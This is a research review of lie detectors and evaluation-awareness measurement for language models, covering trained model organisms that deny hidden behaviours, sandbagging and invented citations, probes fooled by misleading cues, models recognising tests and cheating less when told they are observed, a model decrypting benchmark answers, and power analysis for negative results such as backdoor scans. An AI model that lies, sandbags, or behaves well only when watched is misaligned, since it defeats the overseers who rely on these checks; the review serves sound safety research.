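Cooney and colleagues set out to build better examples. How good these need to be depends on whether a detector has to meet their weak hope or their strong one. A detector that gives auditors hints may be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, so for the weak hope researchers only need to show that the test model misbehaves. The weak hope also suits the possibility that a model has a harmful goal it isn't aware of, which no lie detector could reveal.

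The strong hope is that a detector will support confident statements about a model's beliefs. This is worth pursuing because a single harmful action could be a mistake, whereas evidence that the model knowingly pursued a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. To test this hope, researchers must show that a model believes the opposite of what it says.

The requirement to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says is circular, because meeting it is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases from lies that some method already exposes, which leaves out the most worrying lies, those that no method exposes.

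Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to expose the lies. They trained seven hidden behaviours into two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The behaviours included inventing citations, deliberately failing maths questions in English, and secretly treating the user as female or male. One combination of model and behaviour didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13 model organisms. Each organism mentions its secret in its reasoning but denies it when a user asks. To check that an organism held its belief, the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of that belief.

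A model might learn to write such reasoning without believing it, so the researchers also gave some of the organisms new tasks in which the belief mattered indirectly, such as the French translation. The organisms with a secret about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for an earlier organism from Liars' Bench. The organisms that failed maths questions on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. This is good evidence that the beliefs are more than a memorised response, though it doesn't prove that the model held the belief during each lie.

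For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also prompted 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For the judge, part of this trend may reflect whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge's four lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60, were for older models that don't.

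The table compares results on prompted lies with those on the 13 organisms. The figures for prompted lies come from the original Qwen models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest answers that the detector leaves unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
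| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The two earlier detectors scored close to chance on trained lies, but training may not be the cause. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, these detectors still scored only about 0.5. They apparently can't detect this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did lower its score on the trained lies.

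A poor threshold also explains part of the failure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, which is well above chance. In the bell-curve model, a detector with that AUROC and a well-placed threshold would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Such a detector might give an auditor useful hints, but it is far too weak to fulfill the strong hope.

The judge's score of 0.82 is probably too favourable. The researchers had selected for lies that were visible in the model's reasoning, and the judge was the only detector that read the reasoning. It still made many mistakes, and its score is weak evidence of how well it would detect lies by models whose written reasoning doesn't reveal their intentions.

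### What a judge can know

Judges can do well without reading the reasoning. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account by one of the leading teams, describes two practice datasets. The organisers' basic judge had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the first and 0.56 on the second, where their probes were also close to chance. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that nothing detects the kind of lie in the second dataset.

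Within a month, EleutherAI's improved judge averaged about 0.88 on the harder dataset using text alone. It first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then broke the reply into separate claims and checked them. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised the average only to 0.90. These scores are somewhat inflated, because teams could keep adjusting their methods to the practice datasets.

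EleutherAI acknowledge that their method is partly a fact-checker. It uses the judge's knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's, so it can mistake an honest error for a lie. They expect it to work less well when the suspect knows more than the judge.

Liars' Bench contains lies that are especially hard for a judge to detect. In one of its tests, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. For one Llama model, 78 lies and 112 honest denials are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They differ in whether the model knows the answer, and judges could not detect the lies.

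A probe might catch a lie because activations can reflect whether the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denial of knowledge into a model's reply after questions it could answer and after questions nobody could, then measured the difference in activations. This measure separated the lies from the honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

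### Role-play and misleading cues

Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. Most earlier probes seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the false answers all came with a system prompt describing the character, and the true ones with a prompt describing a helpful assistant, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting which prompt was used.

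The researchers then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and that of one probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.86 to 0.44. An AUROC below 0.5 means a detector tends to rank honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

Whether this is a failure depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. If a prompt can change a model's beliefs, though, the flat-earther may be sincere, and the probe may be right not to flag it. They use the stricter definition because a user receives the same false information either way.

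In another of their tests, which avoids this dispute, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the false answer as more truthful, and the exception was unreliable elsewhere. The probes had apparently learned to detect instruction-following, which usually coincides with truth in their training data.

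*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a probe can score far below 0.5 even when the model contains information about the truth. If the model is always instructed to tell the truth during the probe's training, the true answer and the instructed answer are always the same, so the labels don't distinguish between them. A probe that learns to follow the instructed answer will then be wrong about the truth when the model is instructed to lie. Probes trained this way scored near zero on deceptive examples, while probes trained on a suitable mixture scored 1.000 on the same model.

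Von Klinski and colleagues also built a better probe by adding training examples in which answering truthfully means disobeying the instructions. It scored 0.976 on the characters with shared prompts, and never below 0.9 on any of the three models. The earlier probes failed because of their training data, so their failures don't show a limit on probes in general. But other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 on the characters.

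### Models that believe what they say

A lie detector can also miss a dangerous model because the model isn't lying. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two small models to be hostile to users who asked about one topic. The "liar" was simply hostile, while the "fanatic" first wrote a justification presenting its hostility as protection for the user. In the middle layers of the network, a probe for harmful intent flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21%, and the original, harmless model 33%.

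Haralambiev concludes that probes detect inner conflict, which a sincere believer lacks. But in one control experiment, another probe flagged the fanatic model every time it processed a justification it hadn't written, even though the meaning was the same as in its own. The probe may have been responding to the model's choice of words, and nobody has shown that the model believed what it wrote.

The paper also proves that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the situations that trigger its harmful behaviour are unpredictable enough. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist and that the model's behaviour is as hard to predict as their output. In the experiment, however, the trigger was a topic anyone could recognise. Haralambiev suggests that training could push models towards greater complexity, but leaves open how complex their triggers are.

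The distinction matters even if these small models don't prove it. A model that sincerely thinks a harmful action is right isn't lying when it defends that action, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag the defense. Finding harmful aims also requires examining what the model does, or asking it about its aims and taking the answer seriously.

### Why bad labels weaken negative results too

Bad labels can make a perfect detector look mediocre. Suppose a third of the examples labelled as lies are actually honest, and all the other labels are right. A perfect detector would appear to catch only 67% of lies, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.83. A reader could not tell from the score alone that the labels were at fault.

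Error rates of this size are realistic. One Liars' Bench test uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered correctly in a harmless context. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct, it disagreed in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels, including 46% of those for one kind of flattery, after a language model reviewed them with full background information.

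Hopkins and colleagues' negative result is hard to interpret. Their fine-tuned detectors did poorly on new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned superficial features. But if some of the "lies" were reflexes or sincere statements by a character, the different kinds may have had nothing in common to detect. In that case, a good lie detector should not have transferred from one kind to another.

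Model organisms have the same weakness. Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a model has only learned to give a false answer, a detector that finds no lie may be correct. Asking the model is not a reliable check either. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many organisms, had not been trained to have any of four hidden behaviours, but it falsely confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers.

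Research on human deception has run into similar trouble. Velutharambath and colleagues asked participants to write arguments and labelled each one as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's stated belief. In two of their three collections, they recorded beliefs both before and after the writing, in case writing the argument had changed the person's mind. Language models and other classifiers that had done well on some older collections performed close to chance on all three. The researchers attribute much of the earlier success to accidental features of how the older data were collected. Their negative result rests on better labels, but it covers only written arguments with little at stake.

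Negative results are more convincing when the labels don't depend on uncertain assumptions about what the model believes. The sum of 7 and 6 is 13 whatever the model believes, so a probe that scores "[11]" above the correct answer has failed as a detector of truth. When a detector doesn't flag a supposed schemer, the result is much harder to interpret without a positive control, a case in which researchers know that the model is lying.

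## Can researchers tell whether a model knows it is being tested?

Whether a model has recognised a test, like whether it is lying, depends on what it believes, so researchers have few trustworthy labels for either. They can measure how well models recognise tests by asking whether they are being tested, and the strongest models do well. It is much harder to detect whether a model recognised a particular test without saying so.

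A safety test is informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's knowledge that it is being tested, is part of situational awareness, its knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. A model with enough situational awareness could behave well only when someone is checking.

### How well models recognise tests

Most work on the subject starts from a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks).

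Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark from 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROCs for 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. In the bell-curve model, even an AUROC of 0.89 means recognising only about 28% of tests while mistaking 1% of real conversations for tests.

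Small differences between models mean little, because the scores also depend on how researchers measure them. Questions that worked well for one model lowered the measured AUROC of others by up to 0.08. The identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

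Open models, which anyone can download, do worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts. Twenty-four of the models beat chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning improved AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, and a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.07.

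All these figures measure what models can work out when asked whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Counting explicit mentions

Developers usually check whether a model noticed a test while taking it by having a judge model count explicit mentions of being tested in the first model's written reasoning. The judge can be fairly accurate. Donnelly and colleagues checked 50 of their judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 47. But the count is a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

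A falling count is therefore ambiguous. The model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many as before and mention them less. Figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 quotes, show how far apart the measures can move:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
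| Recognised a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Every row except the first suggests that Opus 4.6 was more aware of tests than Opus 4.5, but someone who saw only the first row might conclude the opposite.

But the jump from 12.5% to 45.5% probably exaggerates the improvement. The rate of correctly picking the test from a pair is equivalent to AUROC, which rose from about 0.72 to 0.80. In the bell-curve model, that improvement would raise recognition of single tests only from 12.5% to about 22%, if the models mistook real conversations for tests as often as before. Much of the remaining rise may come from the models being more willing to answer "evaluation" when asked.

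These figures also don't show that Opus 4.6 silently noticed the tests it didn't mention, because asking the model whether it is being tested changes the input and may prompt a thought it would not otherwise have had. If the model answered honestly, it probably recognised between 2.3% and 45.5% of the tests on its own.

The count also depends on which tests researchers use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, examined early versions of Opus 4.6 and saw "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness". It decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. The Institute's 2.3% therefore reflects its simulated research tasks as much as the model.

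A rise in mentions of being tested is easier to interpret than a fall, because a model that writes about it has at least considered the possibility. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was likely fictional.

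Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The transcripts came from a contrived scenario in which Opus 4.6 could resort to blackmail. The oracle described the activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and Anthropic counted Opus 4.6 as aware if any description suggested that it was. By this measure, unspoken awareness was very common.

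This rule makes false alarms likely. If the oracle wrongly suggested awareness at only 2% of points, and its errors were independent, it would still flag 64% of transcripts from a model that suspected nothing. The readings were probably not pure noise, since they became rarer when Anthropic suppressed activity linked to being tested. But researchers can't reliably estimate how often the model suspected a test without knowing the oracle's error rate.

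### Do probes detect tests or exam questions?

Researchers have also trained probes to tell test prompts from real ones, but misleading cues are a problem here too. Many benchmark questions are multiple choice or follow another fixed layout, while real users write more freely, so a probe can tell them apart by layout alone.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated benchmark format from whether a prompt was a test, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The study used four kinds of prompt: ordinary benchmark questions, real requests to a chatbot, the same kind of requests rewritten in benchmark format, and conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark. A standard probe trained only on the first two kinds labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts. Giving real requests a formal tone without changing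 their layout had almost no effect.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four kinds, so that layout no longer predicted the label. This paired training cut the share of rewritten requests labelled as tests to 7.2%, and the probe correctly labelled all the conversational test prompts.

The paired probe may have learned another shortcut, recognising which collection a prompt came from, because all the real requests came from one collection and all the test prompts from others. It also did not label any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, as a test.

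The labels are a poor basis for judging either probe, because they record where a prompt came from, whereas evaluation awareness concerns how the model interprets it. A model may mistake an ordinary request for a test if the request is laid out like an exam question. In that case, a probe that indicates recognition is correct. Nayan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify Devbunova's prompts, and it mistook nearly all the rewritten requests for tests. Its AUROC was 0.491, about chance, compared with 0.644 on the ordinary chat transcripts. No open model scored above 0.622 on the controlled prompts.

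Smaller models may rely on layout more than larger ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to explain their classifications. Layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% for models near 12 billion. Models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached an answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

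Probe scores also correlate weakly with what models write about being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open models. The probes separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A judge also rated how clearly the model mentioned a test. The correlation between this rating and the probe's score never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction in the activations.

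The low correlation could mean that models often recognise tests without saying so, or that the probes detect something else. It is also partly because models rarely mention being tested. One model received a rating above zero on only 0.17% of its responses, so even a perfect probe could reach a correlation of only about 0.07.

### A model that marks its answers

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply a label for each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models with this habit. They then used edited examples to teach it to stop mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning, while still adding the sign to its answers.

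The sign depends on more than the layout of a question. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, but in 0.1% when the system prompt stated that the model was not under evaluation. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, it appeared in 3% of answers normally and 94% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation.

Without such a statement, however, the sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test, but not where it had suspected the user of testing it. In two agent benchmarks, the sign was rare (6.3% and 0.4%) even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The label is therefore weakest in agent tasks, where Needham and colleagues found that models recognized evaluations best.

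The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared, using three families of methods:

- *Linear probes.* They tested ten, some trained on prompts that stated whether the model was talking to a user or an evaluator, and others on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned tests.
- *The Jacobian Lens.* This translates activations into the words they make more likely later on. The researchers compared the weight on words about testing with the weight on words about real use, in 22 variations.
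- *Activation oracles.* They asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

They built every method on the original model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version from each family, just before the model begins reasoning. WildChat contains real conversations, BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and the other two contain prompts with cues that may suggest a test.

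| Dataset | Best probe | Best lens reading | Best oracle reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

In the bell-curve model, even a detector with the best median, 0.717, would catch only about one recognised test in fifteen at a 1% false positive rate. Results also varied widely around the medians. The lens performed well on WildChat but no better than chance on Triggers, so a user who didn't know which dataset a new situation resembled could not tell how far to trust the lens.

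Some of the higher figures are probably too favourable, partly because the researchers chose the best of many versions after seeing the results, which favours lucky ones. With the same choice of 18 readings, the original model, which lacked the oracle's training, reached a best median of 0.580, not far below the oracle's 0.632. On BBH, a method could do well by telling types of problem apart, because whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The figures for Triggers are uncertain because the sign appeared on only about 5% of its prompts, and the lens's true AUROC there could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.58.

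The experiment also shows that a direction in a model's activations can influence behaviour without being a good detector, so successful steering is not enough to validate a probe. Probes trained on statements about users and evaluators had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56, but adding one of their directions to the activations raised the sign's frequency on StrongREJECT from 3% to 37%. Heidari and colleagues similarly found that their probes' directions could make models mention tests more often, even though the probes' scores barely tracked such mentions.

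The experiment supports a narrow conclusion about one model made with one training recipe. None of the methods tried could reliably predict the sign across four datasets without having learned from it. The activations may still contain the information. Training could have altered them enough to make methods built on the original model unreliable, and a probe trained on the signs might do better. The experiment also can't show how often commercial models recognise tests without saying so. But it gives researchers a strong reason not to treat a low probe score as evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test, unless they have shown that the probe works on that model and kind of task.

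### What system cards report

Developers already use similar tools in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

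This measure doesn't rely on what the model writes, but its accuracy depends on the kind of tools that did poorly on Donnelly and colleagues' model organism. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic's investigator could combine several tools and read the whole transcript. If the pipeline's errors stayed about the same from model to model, the upward trend is more trustworthy than the 43% figure. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

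OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports counts of "verbalized metagaming", or written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. These counts are not comparable with Anthropic's scores, because a model can reason about its grade without asking whether the situation is real. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

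### How much does recognition change behaviour?

Silent recognition matters because, in individual cases, models have clearly behaved differently when they recognised a test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, so its success no longer measured its ability to search.

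Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Donnelly and colleagues review evidence on both sides. Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made a similar change to open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. But a model may still recognize a test after its written remark about the test is removed. Deckenbach and colleagues found that training models on information about evaluations can make them score as safer even if they never mention being tested.

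Anthropic inhibited four directions in Opus 4.6's activations linked to testing or fiction, to try to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. Inhibiting one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Inhibiting the other three had much smaller effects. Rates of blackmail, sabotage and deception in separate tests remained near zero throughout.

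One interpretation is that the model would be somewhat more willing to help with misuse outside tests than the results suggest. Anthropic suggests another interpretation, in which suspicion of a test is part of how the model recognises misuse and would protect it in real use too. The near-zero results are only partly reassuring, because the activation oracle still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness in the blackmail test after the inhibition.

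The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues added different descriptions to harmful requests and gave them to 35 open models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced compliance by 4.8 percentage points on average, while telling them that the situation was real reduced it by 5.8 points. Across the study's experiments, measures of recognition, behaviour and steerability were mostly unrelated, with only one of 15 correlations significant.

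A model's belief about what a test measures may affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tasks were long, and the agents had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated the evaluation's objective. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

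Announcing an evaluation had no effect, but this is weak evidence that awareness is harmless, since the announcement adds no information if the model had already identified the situation as a likely test. Stating the objective did have an effect, and this result is stronger evidence about the effects of awareness because the researchers controlled what they told the model.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable models fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Because the line mentions both the test and what it measures, the experiment can't separate their effects.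 peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and this comparison used one environment.

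## How can "not found" be told from "impossible"?

Donnelly and colleagues could not predict which prompts a model had taken for tests. The model's activations may have contained no usable signal, or their methods may have missed one. A good experiment can make the second explanation unlikely, but only a proof can show that no untried method would find a signal.

### How much does a failed search count?

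A failed search counts against a signal only as far as the search would have found it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into a calculation. It needs the search's power and its false positive rate. After a search that finds nothing,

odds of a signal afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − power) / (1 − false positive rate).

Suppose an investigator scans 200 models, half of which contain a backdoor, with a scanner whose false positive rate is 5%. If the scanner's power is 80%, it finds nothing in 20 of the backdoored models and 95 of the clean ones, so a model that passes has a 17% chance of containing a backdoor (20 out of 115). If the power is only 20%, the scanner passes 80 backdoored models and the same 95 clean ones, and the chance is 46%, only slightly below the initial estimate of 50%.

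The result also depends on how likely the signal was beforehand:

| Power of the search | Signal 10% likely beforehand | Signal 50% likely beforehand | Signal 90% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 9% | 46% | 88% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 32% |

Two people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same negative result without either making a mistake. In the first row, the power equals the false positive rate, so the search is no more likely to report a signal when one exists than when none does, and its failure shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether a signal exists.

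*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if a worthwhile difference existed. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the trial provided almost no evidence for that.

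Low power was common at the time. Altman and Bland cite a review by Freiman and colleagues of 71 trials without significant results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1978–79. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Null results in the same journal looked better by 2015. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 of them and found that the evidence for no effect was strong on average, though it varied widely and was generally stronger in larger trials.

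The title of Altman and Bland's article, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", has become a slogan, but they qualify it themselves. They accept that nobody can prove the absence of a relation, and recommend looking for evidence against the relation when the question is important enough. "There is no evidence" could describe a question that nobody has studied or one with data that point to a small effect or none, and they distinguish the two cases.

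The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. If a signal would make a positive finding more likely, the lack of that finding must make the signal less likely, even if only slightly. He takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is typically not *much* evidence of absence. The 46% in the backdoor example is a case of this.

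A different objection comes from the sciences of the distant past, where researchers seldom expect to find evidence because so little survives. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that geologists still use missing evidence reasonably, because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses. This explains well why a weak negative result can be worth following up, but it doesn't make the result stronger, and the formula already accounts for searches that would probably have failed anyway.

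### Do repeated failures add up?

Several weak searches can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Five independent failed searches with a power of 20% each would lower the probability of a signal from 50% to about 30%, which is still weaker evidence than one failed search with a power of 80%. If all five searches have the same flaw, such as probes trained on the same misleading examples, the last four may add almost nothing to the first.

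Counting failures can also hide a real effect. Altman and Bland describe an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients. Only five trials had found a statistically significant effect, and doctors were slow to recognise the drugs' value. Researchers who combined the data found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Even the count was more favourable than it looked, because if the drugs had done nothing, five or more significant results in 24 trials would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time.

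Even if every detector the researchers tried has failed the usual statistical test, their combined results may show that a weak signal exists, for example if ten detectors each score slightly above chance.

### How strong a signal could the study have missed?

Power depends on the strength of the signal, so a negative result is hard to interpret unless the researchers report the smallest signal they had a good chance of finding. Suppose they test a probe on 50 lies and 50 honest statements. By the usual approximations for the sampling error of an AUROC, they have an 80% chance of a significant result only if the probe's true AUROC is at least about 0.66. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 would, more often than not, fail to produce a significant result. With 500 statements of each kind, that minimum falls from 0.66 to about 0.55.

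Comparisons between models have the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the statistical power of eight sets of test questions used in AI safety. Suppose one version of a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and the next version to 0.5%. A comparison using the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, would detect this improvement only 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per version. A finding of "no significant difference" on AdvBench is therefore very weak evidence that the harm rate has not halved.

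A confidence interval shows which signal strengths remain compatible with the data. In the trial of treatments for bleeding veins, the 95% interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points, so anyone who saw it would have known that the trial had not shown the treatments to be equal.

Researchers can go further with an equivalence test, which can provide positive support for the claim that any effect is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, two one-sided tests:

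1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about.
2. They test whether they can reject an effect at least that large in one direction.
3. They test whether they can reject an effect at least that large in the other direction.
4. If they can reject both, they conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

With the usual 5% error rate, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain. Patients rate their pain on a 100 mm scale, and 9 mm is the difference at which they begin to feel slightly better. Suppose a trial finds a difference of 2 mm between two treatments. If the 90% interval runs from −3 to 7 mm, the trial supports practical equivalence. If it runs from −8 to 12 mm, the trial is inconclusive. Both results would be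 "not significant" in a conventional test. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) argue for equivalence tests to prevent this confusion.

For a detector, the limits might be AUROCs of 0.4 and 0.6. The lower limit matters because a user could reverse the scores of a detector that consistently ranks cases the wrong way round. One of Donnelly and colleagues' methods had a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.58 on one dataset, which is reasonable evidence that its AUROC there was within these limits. If a detector's true AUROC were 0.5, researchers would need about 145 real and 145 innocent cases for an 80% chance of passing this test.

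Researchers have to set the limits before they see the results, as Lakens recommends. Otherwise, someone who sees an interval of 0.45 to 0.64 can decide that an AUROC below 0.65 is useless.

### Positive controls

The most direct way to learn a method's power is to try it on cases known to contain the signal. Suppose researchers plant backdoors in 20 models, and their scanner finds 16. The best estimate of its power is 80%, but with so few models the true figure could be from 56% to 94%. In the earlier example, where a backdoor was 50% likely before the scan, a model that passes would have a 6% to 31% chance of containing one.

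If the scanner finds none of the 20 planted backdoors, its failure to find one in another model is nearly worthless as evidence. The control is still useful because it shows that the problem is in the method.

Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability. But they almost never report how often their testing procedure brings that capability out, and without this figure nobody can weigh a clean result. The false positive rate matters too, because a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a failure informative. In one of Kaur's examples, testers get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail to get it from a model that was 50% likely to be dangerous, that probability falls to 10%. If they could get harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, the same failure would lower the probability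 only to 40%.

A positive control is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real target. A scanner that finds crudely planted backdoors may miss carefully hidden ones, and a model that recognises a test may hide a capability that a control model displays. The best available controls for lie detectors are the model organisms whose beliefs Cooney and colleagues checked.

Blinding can also strengthen a negative result, because people who know which samples should contain a signal may interpret unclear readings to match what they expect. *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, an article by a retrovirus specialist, discusses a claimed link between a virus called XMRV and chronic fatigue syndrome. One team looked for the virus in properly blinded samples and titled its paper "Absence of evidence". The specialist thought this title was too modest, because the team had found "firm evidence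 of absence".

### What no cases in 300 trials can show

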